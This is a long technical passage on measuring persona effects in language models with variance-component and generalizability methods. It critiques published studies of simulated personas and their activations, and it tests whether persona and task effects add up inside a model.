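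Subtraction can produce a negative variance estimate. For personas, this happens when their averages differ by less than expected from interaction and noise alone. The true component is then probably small, and many analysts report it as zero, although doing this routinely makes estimates of small components too large on average. Other methods, such as *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML), rule out negative values from the start. REML finds the variances that make the data most probable, while accounting for the fixed effects that must also be estimated. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025) says that mean squares, maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimation usually give very similar results unless negative components occur.

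REML is also convenient when cells are missing. In a tutorial with simulated ratings, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) reports that REML and the mean-square formulas agreed to three decimals on a complete table, and that deleting 3 percent of the ratings at random changed no REML component by more than 0.001. But the judge in a persona pipeline removes failed performances, not random ones, and these may come from the cells where persona and question interact most. A fit to the remaining responses therefore describes the interaction only among successful performances.

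### Thousands of coordinates at once

Modeling all the coordinates jointly is rarely practical. With 4,096 coordinates, each covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and 275 personas give only 274 degrees of freedom for estimating the persona covariance matrix.

The mean-square formulas still give an estimate if each squared length is replaced with a matrix of squares and cross products, but the resulting persona matrix generally has negative variances. Persona averages vary in at most 274 independent directions, while the interaction mean square, which the formula subtracts, is generally positive in all 4,096. The estimated persona variance is therefore negative in at least 3,822 directions. These negative values balance overestimates elsewhere, so the trace is still correct on average. Setting them to zero would make the trace too large on average.

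The usual shortcut is to keep the leading principal components and fit a separate model to the coordinates along each. In a complete table, the mean-square estimates from all the components add up to the trace that a joint analysis would give. REML estimates may add up to more, because each separate fit keeps its variance estimates from going below zero. Separate fits omit the covariance between components, such as whether personas that score high on the first also score high on the second. The variance along any direction that mixes two components depends on that covariance. For a researcher who has such a direction in mind, projecting the activations onto it and fitting one model to the projections is simpler.

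The data used to compute the components also matter. Principal component analysis of role vectors picks the directions in which persona averages differ most, so persona will account for a larger share of the variance along those directions than in the space as a whole. Components computed from all the cells, or from separate data, don't have this bias. Either way, the researcher should report how much variance lies outside the components kept.

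### How reliable a persona vector is

Generalizability theory uses the components to predict how well an average would hold up in a new sample of questions. The *generalizability coefficient* of a persona vector is

σ²(persona) / [σ²(persona) + σ²(interaction)/n + σ²(noise)/(nR)].

The coefficient is roughly the correlation to expect between two sets of persona vectors, each computed from its own sample of n questions and centered on its own mean. If the persona variance is 5, the interaction variance is 20 and the noise variance is 25, then with one replicate the coefficient is 5/(5 + 45/240) = 0.96 for 240 questions and 5/(5 + 45/8) = 0.47 for eight.

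| Number of questions | One replicate | Five replicates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 240 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Adding new questions helps more than repeating the same ones. Forty responses per persona give 0.62 if they are five answers to each of eight questions, and 0.82 if they are one answer to each of 40 questions.

The coefficient can be as high as 0.96 even when a persona's effect on the activations varies greatly from question to question. In this example, the interaction variance is four times the persona variance. Leaving noise aside, the part of the activation specific to the persona has a variance of 25 on any single question, and a perfectly measured persona vector would account for only 5 of that, or 20 percent. The vector is reliable because the 240 interactions nearly cancel in the average, though they remain in every cell. A persona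 variance of 5 with no interaction and a noise variance of 45 would give the same coefficient. Nearly identical persona vectors from two halves of a question list are therefore evidence that the average is reliable, but not that the interaction is small.

If the questions are fixed, the interaction is no longer error, because each persona's average interaction over those questions is part of what the researcher wants to measure. The term σ²(interaction)/n therefore appears in the numerator as well as the denominator. This raises the coefficient for eight questions from 0.47 to 0.71, but the higher figure is correct only for claims about those eight questions.

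The main effects of questions cancel only if every persona answers the same questions. When each persona gets its own random sample of n questions, the *dependability coefficient* accounts for these effects by adding σ²(question)/n to the denominator. With a question variance of 50, the coefficient is 0.30 for eight questions and 0.93 for 240.

### Topics and system-prompt wording

The coefficient assumes that a persona's interactions on different questions are independent. In practice, a ghost that responds unusually to one question about death will probably respond unusually to the next. Adding topic as a level above question takes care of this. Each persona now has a persona-by-topic effect, which applies to every question on a topic, and a persona-by-question effect within the topic, which applies to one question only. With q questions in each topic,

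σ²(persona × topic) = [MS(persona × topic) − MS(persona × question within topic)] / (qR).

With t topics, the error in a persona vector becomes

σ²(persona × topic)/t + σ²(persona × question within topic)/(tq) + σ²(noise)/(tqR).

Only more topics can reduce the first term. The table compares three ways of choosing 240 questions, assuming that the interaction variance of 20 in the example is split equally between the two levels. The last column gives the coefficient a researcher would typically calculate from a model without topics.

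| Questions | Coefficient for new topics | Coefficient if the model leaves out topics |
|---|---|---|
| One on each of 240 topics | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 20 on each of 12 topics | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 240 on a single topic | 0.33 | 0.99 |

The apparent reliability rises as the real reliability falls because, with a single topic, the persona-by-topic effect is the same for every question, and the simpler model counts it as part of the persona effect.

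Researchers who care about a few particular topics, such as medicine and weapons, can treat topic as fixed. Each persona then has a separate universe score, and in effect a separate persona vector, for each topic. The covariance between those vectors indicates how far a persona's effect on one topic predicts its effect on another.

In *The Assistant Axis*, each role has its own five system prompts, so prompt wording is *nested* in persona. If every role used the same five templates, wording would be crossed with persona, and a template could also have a main effect. Nested wording adds σ²(wording)/w to the error variance of a persona vector, where w is the number of wordings per persona. Adding questions doesn't reduce this term, so with a persona variance of 5 and a wording variance of 2, the coefficient can't exceed 0.71 with one wording per persona or 0.93 with five.

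The effect of a wording can also depend on the question. In Lu and colleagues' data, this interaction is confounded with sampling noise, but the average effect of a wording can be estimated separately because each wording was used with all 240 questions. Whether two prompts are wordings of the same persona is a matter of judgment. Kishore points out that a paraphrase that adds a criterion to a scoring rubric is a different instrument. Similarly, a system prompt that makes the ghost vengeful arguably describes another persona.

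### Intervals and tests

The 66,000 cells in Lu and colleagues' table amount to far fewer than 66,000 independent observations, because all the cells in a row share one persona effect. *Bootstrapping* gives a confidence interval by re-estimating the components on many random resamples of the data. Each resample should draw whole personas and whole questions with replacement, since drawing individual cells would usually give intervals that are much too narrow.

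Drawing whole questions biases the estimated persona variance upward. Some questions appear twice in a resample, and a persona's responses to the two copies are identical, which looks like a consistent persona effect. On average, this adds [σ²(interaction) + σ²(noise)/R]/n to the estimate. In the running example, where the true persona variance is 5, the addition is 0.2 with 240 questions and 5.6 with eight. Brennan has derived corrections for this kind of bias in crossed designs.

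The variance of a random effect can't be estimated precisely from few levels, whichever method is used to compute the interval. In Kishore's tutorial, which includes three language models as raters, the estimated variance between models is 0.077, with a 95 percent interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A study with three personas would estimate the variance between personas about as imprecisely along any one direction.

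A *permutation test* can check whether personas differ on average. The researcher shuffles the persona labels separately within each question, recomputes MS(persona)/MS(interaction), and repeats this many times. If the real ratio exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, the persona effect is unlikely to be an accident of interaction and noise. Shuffling each question separately assumes that interactions are independent between questions. This may not hold when several questions share a topic, so it is then safer to apply the same shuffle to every question on a topic and divide by MS(persona × topic) instead.

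### Applications to model outputs

Three studies from 2026 show these methods at work on ratings and predictions produced by language models. Their percentages are not estimates for activations.

Kishore's tutorial uses artificial data in which 120 learners of English each write a request to a professor. Three language models score every request five times under each of four wordings of the same rubric, for a total of 7,200 scores. The five runs of any one combination agree closely (median 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet the generalizability coefficient for a single score is only 0.74, because the models rank the requests differently, which can't be detected by rerunning one model with one wording. The request accounts for 67.5 percent of the variance, the interaction between request and model for 9.5 percent, and variation between runs for 6.7 percent. Five runs raise the coefficient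 to 0.78, whereas two wordings on each of two models raise it to 0.88 with only four calls.

Kishore chose the variances in advance, so the tutorial illustrates the calculation but provides no evidence about real models. The simulated models also reward longer requests more than human raters do, and the reliability figures include this bias as signal. Persona vectors have the same weakness. If a bard always writes longer answers than an analyst, the bard's vector will include anything in the activations that tracks length, and a high reliability coefficient will only confirm that this happens consistently.

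*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) analyzes real model outputs. The study crossed 189 recorded interviews with 330 "raters", one for each combination of 11 open models, five instruction wordings, three answer formats and two transcript versions. Lin estimated the variance components of the depression score from expected mean squares. Stable differences between the people interviewed accounted for 10.5 percent of the variance, the choice of model for 30.0 percent, the interaction between model and answer format for 15.8 percent, and the interaction between person and model for 8.1 percent. The dependability coefficient was 0.11 for one model with one wording, format and transcript version. Averaging over all the models, wordings and formats raised it only to 0.53. In a second set of 86 interviews, the person and model shares were similar,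 at 13.0 and 26.2 percent.

One of the wordings gave the model the persona of an experienced psychiatrist. Switching from the questionnaire's own wording to this persona changed a median of 7 percent of screening decisions, compared with 35 percent for switching models. But the models had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning, so these percentages may differ for stronger systems.

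Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, examined models that play real people. In one of their datasets, GPT-4.1 received a detailed description of each of 1,728 survey participants and predicted that person's answers to a selection of 133 questions. Ahn and colleagues fitted a crossed random-effects model to the absolute size of the prediction errors. The participant accounted for 5.2 percent of the variance, the question for 9.5 percent, and the residual for 85.3 percent. Each person answered each question once, so the residual mixes the interaction between person and question with noise, and its size does not show that the interaction is large. Taking absolute values can also create an interaction by itself, because it is a nonlinear step.

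To separate the two, Ahn and colleagues used a survey in which 2,057 people had answered questions from a set of 49 twice, about four weeks apart. After they removed the average answer to each question, the person accounted for 6.4 percent of the remaining variance, the stable interaction between person and question for 54.8 percent, and noise for 38.8 percent. These shares describe the human answers, not the model's errors, and can't be used to divide up the 85.3 percent. The intervals came from resampling people but not questions, so they don't account for a different choice of questions.

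These human data resemble the invented example of the persona vector. The interaction is about 8.5 times as large as the person component, yet the reliability formula gives a coefficient of about 0.79 for a person's average over 240 such questions. The coefficient would be higher if people's overall averages had not shifted slightly between the two occasions, which extra questions can't correct. People's own earlier answers recovered 58 percent of the stable interaction, while the predictions of a related model, GPT-4.1-mini, recovered about 10 percent.

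## Published shares of persona and question variance

Published estimates of the share of variance attributed to persona range from less than 2 percent to more than 90 percent. The studies differ in what they measure (such as answers, probabilities or activations), what they include in the total variance, and what they call a persona. Nearly all the figures describe model outputs.

### Model outputs: a test for simulated police officers

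In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) had language models play police officers. Each officer had a detailed profile with a life history and one of eight types, such as "Tough Cop" or "Problem Solver". The models took a *situational judgment test*, which describes difficult situations at work and offers several reasonable actions for each. Every scenario had six actions, one for each of six personality traits. The model, which was Gemma 3 4B in most of the analyses, answered five times for each of 150,000 pairs of officer and scenario, and the researchers kept only the most common answer for each pair.

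The scenario accounted for 38.9 percent of the variance in these answers and the persona for 3.75 percent, leaving a residual of 57.3 percent. The persona share is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since shuffling the persona labels rarely produced a share as large (p = 0.002).

Keeping only the most common of five answers leaves the interaction between officer and scenario combined with noise in the residual. Yost and colleagues argue that the residual is not just noise, because only 5.3 percent of pairs had a tie for the most common answer. But five answers split between two actions can never tie, even if the model picks each action with equal probability. Analyzing the five answers separately would have given a direct estimate of the noise.

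Repeated runs in another study suggest that noise can make up most of a residual. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered survey questions as simulated people, each defined by 31 attributes. Those attributes left a variance of 0.147 unexplained, on a scale where the variance among human respondents is 1. When the model answered repeatedly as the same person, its answers had a variance of 0.098, about two-thirds of that residual. For individual survey outcomes, the ratio ranged from 55 to 75 percent. The ratio is approximate because the two variances come from different samples, and the remaining third may contain interactions or persona effects that a linear model missed.

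Another problem with the police study is that variance requires numbers, but the six actions have no natural order. Yost and colleagues numbered the six traits from 0 to 5 in alphabetical order for a different analysis, and they seem to have used the same codes to divide the variance. Applied to the average frequency of each trait in their results, the codes give a variance of 2.37, close to the reported total of 2.40. If they did use these codes, a switch from conscientiousness (1) to honesty-humility (4) counts nine times as much as a switch from agreeableness (0) to conscientiousness, only because of alphabetical order. It would be better to give each action its own yes-or-no variable and add up the six variances, as one does with the coordinates of an activation. That could move the shares in either direction.

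The shares also depend on which personas and questions the researchers sampled. All the personas are police officers, so a table that included bards and ghosts would probably have a larger persona variance. Each scenario has its own six actions, so the scenario share includes differences in how the actions are worded. In some scenarios, the conscientious action may be the obvious choice for anyone. The ratio of about ten to one between the scenario and persona shares could be very different in other tests.

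### Activations: variance inside the persona subspace

The best-known figure for activations comes from Lu and colleagues, who analyzed 18,777 responses to ordinary chat messages. They found that between 19.4 and 33.6 percent of the variance in activations, depending on the model, lay along the components of persona space. This range does not divide the variance into a share due to persona and a share due to the question.

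But these responses came from the default Assistant, except in any chats where a user asked for role-play. With only one persona, there is no persona variance, so the variation in these activations came from the messages, random sampling, or drift in the Assistant's character.

In symbols, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations and P the matrix that projects them onto the persona components. The published figure is

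trace(PΣ) / trace(Σ).

Since Σ is the sum of persona, question, interaction and noise matrices, all four contribute to the numerator. A persona share would have only the trace of the persona matrix in the numerator. Suppose the total variance is 100 units, none of it due to persona. If questions contribute 22 units inside the subspace and noise contributes 4, the published figure would be 26 percent and the persona share would be zero. Choosing P from role vectors makes it sensitive to personas but does not exclude variance due to questions.

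Questions probably contribute to the variance inside the persona subspace, since the user's message accounted for more than half of the variation along the Assistant Axis in Lu and colleagues' long conversations. Lu and colleagues suggest that the variance outside the subspace probably reflects the content and syntax of the response. This is plausible, but content can affect the variance inside it too.

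The figure is also not an upper limit on a persona's effect. The principal component analysis used only averages over questions, so a persona's effect on a few questions may lie largely outside the subspace. A dataset with many personas could also have much more variance inside the subspace.

The overlap between persona space and ordinary chat is greater than chance would produce. Nineteen random directions in the 8,192-dimensional activation space of Llama 3.3 70B would capture about 0.2 percent of the variance on average. But activations concentrate much of their variance in a few directions, so almost any set of components computed from real text will capture far more than random ones. A more useful comparison would be with the same number of components computed from the question averages in Lu and colleagues' table. If those captured as much of the chat variance as the persona components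 do, there would be little reason to associate that variance with personas in particular.

*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) compares the effects of personality and topic more directly. It studies *neurons* (individual units inside the layers) that respond to personality traits in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. In a principal component analysis of their activation patterns, the largest distance between topics within a single trait was of the same order of magnitude as the distance between distinct personalities. This is some evidence that a persona's activations change considerably with the subject. However, the largest distance tends to grow with the number of topics. The comparison also does not separate shifts that all personalities share (main effects of topic) from shifts specific to one personality.

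### What researchers count as persona

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), the persona is the apparent writer of the user's message, not a character the model plays. Two language models were told to preserve every fact as they each rewrote 1,000 consumer complaints about financial companies in 36 styles that combined age, type of place, education and social class. A decision model called Jev then gave the probability of each possible remedy, with the options in six different orders. Priest fitted a crossed random-effects model to the resulting 432,000 observations. The table shows how the probability of a monetary remedy varied among versions of the same complaint.

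| Source | Share of within-complaint variance |
|---|---|
| Persona, averaged over complaints | 0.04% |
| Persona effects specific to a complaint that recur with both rewriting models | 1.5% |
| Other persona interactions | 0.06% |
| Which model rewrote the complaint | 47% |
| Complaint × persona × rewriting model | 39% |
| Option order and noise | 12% |

Persona effects that recur with both rewriting models therefore account for about 1.6 percent of the variance, nearly all of it interaction. The 39 percent term is harder to interpret because each rewriting model produced only one text per complaint and persona, so the term combines the effects of that text's particular wording with any persona effect that appears in only one model's version. Priest considers it mostly paraphrase. On a scale from 0 to 1, Jev's probabilities differed by an average of 0.091 between two paraphrases in the same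 persona and by 0.092 between paraphrases in different personas. Scoring an identical text twice gave a difference of 0.021. Changing the persona therefore added almost nothing to the difference made by having another model rewrite the complaint.

With only one rewriting model, the 39 percent would have been combined with the 1.5 percent, and the interaction between persona and complaint would have looked about 27 times as large as the part that recurred. An activation study with only one system prompt per persona could overstate the interaction in the same way.

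Jev did respond to the content of the complaints, since adding or removing facts relevant to the remedy had 75 times the effect of the largest persona gap. Two independent language models flagged potentially important changes of fact in 3.3 and 11.7 percent of the rewrites. The 1.6 percent is not directly comparable to the 3.75 percent for police officers, because Priest removed the differences between complaints from the total, while Yost and colleagues kept the differences between scenarios in theirs.

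Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, systematically varied the wording of prompts that had models play characters. They combined five personas with five versions each of the persona description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the answer symbols, such as 1 to 5 or A to E. They wrote the versions of the persona descriptions and took the others from published research. The combinations give 3,125 prompts for each item. They tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a 44-item personality questionnaire and a shorter one about darker traits.

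They measured the probability of each of the five possible answers. They compared these distributions using the *1-Wasserstein distance*, the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other. Moving all the probability one step along the answer scale counts as 1. From these distances they computed a sum of squares for each component of the prompt. The *artifact share* is the sum of squares for the four wording components divided by the sum of squares for those components and the persona together. For many items it exceeded 50 percent, even in models with 14 billion parameters. Changing the task instruction or the answer symbols usually shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did.

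The artifact share compares the combined effect of four wording components with the effect of the persona, so it would be 80 percent if all five components had equal effects. At 50 percent, the persona has four times the effect of the average wording component. The denominator excludes interactions between components, which Schwager and colleagues report to be large. Their five personas were ordinary people from an existing dataset and may not have differed much on the traits in the questionnaire.

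Most activation studies give every persona the same task instruction and answer format. This prevents either from creating false differences between personas, although the observed differences may be specific to that instruction and format. The wording of the persona is harder to hold constant.

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) represented each of 14 "personas", including political views, ethical theories and personality traits, with statements that matched or contradicted it. They gave these statements to three models and recorded the activation at the last token of each statement. The personas differed most in the last third of the layers. In Llama 3 8B, political views had the most distinctive activations, while ethical theories overlapped more. But persona and topic can't be separated in these results, because the personas weren't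 compared on common questions. For example, a statement supporting marriage equality and one about enjoying risk differ in subject as well as in who might make them. The models were also reading the statements, which may differ from playing someone who believes them.

### How response text gets into the activations

A similar mixture of persona and text occurs whenever researchers average activations over a response. Write s for the system prompt, q for the question and y₁, …, y_T for the T tokens of the response. The average is

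h̄ = (1/T) Σₜ h(s, q, y₁, …, yₜ).

The persona enters this formula through s, and also through which words are written and how many. A ghost persona that writes about moonlight will have activations that reflect moonlight, and some of the same activations would appear if an ordinary assistant read the same passage.

Response length alone can make two personas' average projections differ. Suppose an activation's projection onto some direction rises by 0.01 with each token and is the same for all personas at any given position. If an analyst writes 100 tokens and a bard writes 300, their average token positions are 50.5 and 150.5, so their average projections differ by 1 unit.

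Asking all personas the same questions doesn't solve this. *Many Are My Names* (2026), for example, computes a direction from the Assistant toward other personas by averaging activations over the response tokens, to capture the effect across the whole response. The average also captures differences in what the personas wrote.

How much that matters depends on the purpose. A signal that comes from the text is still useful for detecting that a model has slipped into a character, though reading the text might be an easier way to get it. To support a claim about how the model represents the character internally, the signal must reflect more than the words. In one check, Lu and colleagues passed the responses of Gemma 2 27B through its base version, which lacks the training that makes it an assistant, and obtained nearly identical principal components. They conclude that the base model probably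 already contains these axes of persona. But both versions processed the same words, so the components would also agree if they mainly reflected the text.

An activation recorded at the last prompt token comes before the response, so the response's words and length can't affect it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* uses this method with prompts that contain only an instruction to play a persona. This gives one vector per persona at each layer and removes any effect of the question, but it also leaves no interaction between persona and question to measure. A full table would contain the activation at the last prompt token for every combination of persona and question.

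The wording and length of the system prompt can still affect the result. More seriously, the last prompt token may reveal little about the rest of the response. The model uses it to predict the first token of the response, and a ghost and an analyst may both begin with "I". A persona that becomes distinctive only in the third sentence could look weak at this position. Activations there are useful for studying what the model has computed before it answers, but not how it maintains a character.

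Forcing a common response means feeding the model the same response after each persona's system prompt and comparing activations at the same tokens. Differences between personas can then come only from the prompt. But the choice of response matters, because a plain answer written by the Assistant is out of character for the ghost persona, and the model may process it as a sign that the ghost has stopped performing.

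Crossing the system prompts with the responses avoids having to choose. For a single question, the projections on some direction might be:

| | Analyst's response | Ghost's response |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst's system prompt** | 10 | 5 |
| **Ghost's system prompt** | 8 | 4 |

In this invented example, the usual method compares the analyst's prompt and response with the ghost's prompt and response, and finds a difference of 6. Changing only the system prompt makes a difference of 2 with the analyst's response and 1 with the ghost's, or 1.5 on average. Changing only the response makes a difference of 5 or 4, depending on the prompt, or 4.5 on average. The averages add up to 6, so three-quarters of the usual difference comes from the response text. This way of splitting the difference would work on any stored set of responses. It requires more passes through the model but no new responses,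 and in a large table each persona could be paired with just a few of the others' responses.

Priest's results suggest that rewriting all the responses in one neutral style leaves traces of persona. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the complaints in a single plain style, persona's share of the variance in vocabulary fell from 72 percent to 32 percent, and the rewriting introduced new variation in wording.

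Modeling length is the easiest remedy, because it needs only the existing activations and a token count. It is also the weakest, because responses of equal length can contain entirely different words. The usual correction fits one line relating activation to length and subtracts the line's predicted value from each response's activation, which works only if length has the same effect in every persona.

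*Persona Intensity Produces a Dose-Response Shift in KV-Cache Spectral Shape*, a self-published study by Glitchlit Systems and Liberation Labs, shows how much this assumption can matter. It tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with five system prompts, from neutral to fully in character. It analyzed summaries of the *KV cache*, the vectors a model stores for earlier tokens and uses when processing later ones, rather than residual-stream activations. With one slope for all groups, 9 of 16 comparisons between personas remained significant after correction for multiple tests, with differences of up to 2.83 standard deviations. When each group had its own slope, every comparison fell to about chance level.

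The personas may still have had an effect. Suppose a measurement starts from zero and rises by 1 unit per 100 tokens for a plain persona and by 3 for a theatrical one. At 200 tokens they differ by 4 units, and at 400 tokens by 8. A model with separate slopes would give both the same starting point and count the whole difference as an effect of length, even though the slopes differ because of the persona. The result does rule out a persona shift of the same size at every length, which is what a single persona vector would represent.

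Adjusting for length can also remove part of a persona's real effect, because the persona causes some responses to be longer. The adjustment may compare unusually short responses from a talkative persona with typical ones from a terse persona, and those short responses may be unrepresentative in other ways. The same study later found that one measure of the cache's shape rose steadily with persona intensity. This result needs replication because it followed several failed analyses and came from a one-way analysis of variance, which has no term for length.

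Of the three remedies, only crossing prompts with responses measures how much of a persona vector comes from text. Reading at the last prompt token is simpler and makes a good second measurement. To find out whether an interaction at that token carries over into the response, researchers could borrow a method that Ahn and colleagues used to compare human answers with predictions. Let a be the projection at the last prompt token and b the average projection over the response. Estimating the interaction variance for a, for b and for their sum gives the covariance of the two interactions:

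covariance = [variance of (a + b) − variance of a − variance of b] / 2.

A covariance near zero would mean that the interaction in the response has little linear relationship to the interaction present before the model began to write.

### Persons and situations in human data

Psychologists have argued about similar percentages for more than half a century. In the 1960s, critics of personality research claimed that traits such as anxiety or honesty do not carry over well from one situation to another. According to W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate*, they argued that personality measurements can predict behavior only to a limited extent, and that situations must therefore matter more. That conclusion doesn't follow, because if persons account for 5 percent of the variance, the other 95 percent may include noise and interactions between persons and situations, as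 well as the effects of situations alone. Readers could make the same mistake with the 3.75 percent for simulated police officers.

Norman Endler and J. McVicker Hunt tried to settle the matter by measuring all the sources of variance at once. In their S-R Inventory of Anxiousness, each person rates how strongly they would show each of several reactions, such as a faster heartbeat, in each of several situations, so the design is crossed. *Interactionism in Psychology and Education* (Violato, 1988) reviews this work and later studies of hostility, conformity and academic achievement. The interaction between person and situation typically accounted for more variance than either persons or situations alone.

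*Trait and other sources of variance in the S-R inventory of anxiousness* (1975) points out that the inventory had a reliability of 0.95, although persons accounted for only 5 percent of the variance. Both can be true because each person's score is an average over many ratings, and persona vectors are averages too. If interaction and noise account for 40 percent of the variance in single ratings, the generalizability coefficient for the average of 150 ratings is about 0.95. If the published percentages are variance components, the same formula gives about 0.91 for a simulated police officer's average over 150 scenarios.

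The article also objects to counting variance from situations and types of reaction in the total when judging how much persons matter. Since everyone faces the same situations, a situation that frightens everybody doesn't make it harder to tell an anxious person from a calm one. Adding a few terrifying situations would lower the persons' percentage without making people any more alike. Leaving scenarios out of the total for the police officers raises the persona share from 3.75 to 6.1 percent. The person share in Ahn and colleagues' human survey answers, which also leaves out differences between questions, is 6.4 percent. These two numbers are probably close by coincidence, since the scoring of the police test is arbitrary.

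Harry and Feng report far more extreme figures from posts by 1,667 Reddit users, with three posts per user, each from a different forum and scored on 26 traits. The original analysis did not correct for noise and attributed 26 to 28 percent of the variance to differences between persons. After correction, that share is only about 1 percent. With only three scores per person, noise alone could produce most of the original figure. If post scores have a variance of 1 and people don't differ, the averages of three posts have a variance of 1/3, and an uncorrected calculation could give a person share of (1/3)/(1/3 + 1), or 25 percent.

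When Claude Haiku 4.5 played simulated versions of these users with fixed personas, differences between personas accounted for 91 percent of the variance in five personality traits. Adding a neutral mention of the forum to the prompt reduced this to 80 percent. Harry and Feng conclude that fixed personas make simulated people much too consistent. The direction of the difference is convincing, but part of its size comes from the design, because the prompt states a trait of the person and then asks for a personality rating. In the police study, the model chose among six concrete actions in widely differing scenarios, and the persona share was under 4 percent. A researcher can obtain almost any persona share by changing how much the questions vary.

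The 99 percent of variance within real persons doesn't measure interaction either. People chose their own forums, so the table is not crossed and the within-person variance can't be split cleanly.

The choice of situations was also a problem in the early studies. Kameoka and Tanaka-Matsumi (1981), in *The appropriateness of using the S-R Inventory of Anxiousness*, object that the inventory's situations and reactions were not randomly selected, which affected the percentages. According to the encyclopedia article *Person-Situation Debate*, psychologists had accepted by the end of the debate both that people differ stably from one another and that their behavior changes with the situation. This left open which people change in which situations. Violato complains that variance components describe an interaction without predicting it, and Kameoka and Tanaka-Matsumi recommend designs built around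 specific characteristics of persons and situations. For language models, that would mean labeling the questions by topic in advance and testing specific predictions, such as that a con artist persona's activations depart most from their usual pattern on questions about money.

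## Whether persona and task add up inside the model

In *As X, Do Y*, Xu tests whether the effects of a persona and a task on an activation simply add. To do this, Xu removes the interaction between the two effects and compares the outputs.

### Removing the interaction from one activation

Xu compares a baseline prompt with three others that change the persona, the task or both. The baseline persona is "a thoughtful person", and the baseline task is to advise someone facing a difficult decision. Subtracting the baseline activation h₀ from the other three activations gives a persona shift a, a task shift b and a combined shift c. The interaction is c − a − b.

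The short grid pairs Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou with three tasks: commenting on universal basic income, writing a haiku about Monday mornings and recommending a book. Xu ran these 12 pairs on Gemma 2 2B and on two Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The long grid pairs eight detailed personas, such as a chef who has run three Michelin-starred kitchens, with six tasks. Xu ran these 48 pairs on Gemma and the smaller Qwen model.

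If persona and task add, the activation for both together should be h₀ + a + b. Xu tests this additive prediction by letting the model write ten tokens normally, then feeding it the same ten tokens with the prediction in place of the true activation at one layer and one token. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much the probabilities for the next token change:

KL = Σ p(token) × log[p(token) / q(token)],

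where p is the original probability, q is the probability after the edit, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and it has no upper limit.

The table gives the median KL for Gemma at the last prompt token on the short grid. For scale, the right-hand column shows the error that would produce the same KL if the model had originally split its probability 50–50 between two tokens.

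| Layer | Median KL | Equivalent error on a 50–50 choice |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0004 | 51–49 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 63–37 |
| 14 | 0.371 | 86–14 |
| 18 | 1.371 | 98–2 |

Xu uses 0.1 as a rough limit for an essentially harmless edit. By that standard, the additive prediction works up to layer 10 and fails by layer 14, about halfway through the model. At the first two tokens of the answer, it still works at layer 14, with medians of 0.049 and 0.060. In the Qwen models, the medians at the last prompt token stay below 0.08 at every layer Xu lists for the short grid.

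On the long grid, Gemma's medians at the last prompt token are 0.072, 0.229 and 0.518 at layers 10, 14 and 18. The median is larger than the other grid's at layer 10 but smaller at layers 14 and 18, so Xu's claim that the longer personas give larger values is true only at layer 10. The rise with depth appears in both grids and is the more dependable result.

That rise has more than one possible explanation. Persona and task may combine additively at first and interact later. But an edit at layer 6 also leaves about 20 layers in which the last token can pick up the persona again from the persona text, whereas an edit at layer 18 leaves only about eight. And little information about the persona may have reached the last token by layer 6. Subtracting the whole persona shift at that layer would be a useful control. If the KL were still close to 0.0004, the low value for the additive prediction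 would not be evidence of additivity. Xu gives no KL for that edit.

### Geometric size and causal size

Xu measures the interaction's length relative to the combined shift, |c − a − b| / |c|. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaFactor*, use a different denominator. Their work concerns models that adapt to individual users. They add a user's history to a prompt, or a list of general principles for personalizing answers, or both, and define the *normalized interaction residual* as

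|c − a − b| / (|a| + |b|),

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. The user's question is the same in all four prompts, so the residual shows whether two kinds of information about the user add up. It does not test whether a persona and a question do, although the formula would work for them too.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the two-by-two table used earlier to explain main effects, moving the baseline from question 1 to question 2 raises Xu's ratio from 0.55 to 0.89 but lowers the residual from 0.67 to 0.40. Figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same formula and baseline.

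*PersonaFactor* defines the residual but gives no values for it. Su and colleagues report that history and principles together move the activation further than either does alone, and they conclude that the combination produces additional changes. Simple addition would also move the activation further. For example, perpendicular shifts of lengths 3 and 4 add up to a shift of length 5.

Xu does not give values for the ratio either, but the published cosine similarities set a minimum for it. If the angle between c and a + b is θ, the interaction is at least sin θ times as long as c, the combined shift. For the smaller Qwen at layer 7 on the long grid, the median cosine is 0.862, so in at least half the pairs the interaction is at least 51 percent as long as c. The median KL is only 0.030. For Gemma at layer 14, the minimum is similar, at 58 percent, but the median KL is 0.229.

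Length is a poor guide to influence because the output is more sensitive to some directions than to others. For a small interaction γ,

KL ≈ ½ γᵀMγ,

where the matrix M describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to changes in each direction. Suppose M gives one coordinate a sensitivity of 0.01 and another a sensitivity of 1. An interaction of length 4 along the first coordinate produces a KL of 0.08, while an interaction of length 1 along the second produces 0.5. The longer interaction would dominate a table of variance shares, but the shorter one has six times the effect on the output.

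Xu suggests another explanation but doesn't test it. Before a layer reads an activation, the model divides it by its root-mean-square size, a step called *RMSNorm*. Two activations that differ only in length therefore give the layer the same input, so this step might absorb part of the interaction.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) gives a formula that limits how much this can explain. When the model normalizes an activation x, any small change along x disappears, and any change perpendicular to x is divided by the size of x. The persona shift is normalized too, so normalization can shrink the interaction relative to the persona shift only if a larger share of the interaction than of the persona shift lies along x. The model also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which could weaken an interaction concentrated in a few outlier coordinates. Anyone with Xu's activations could check this.

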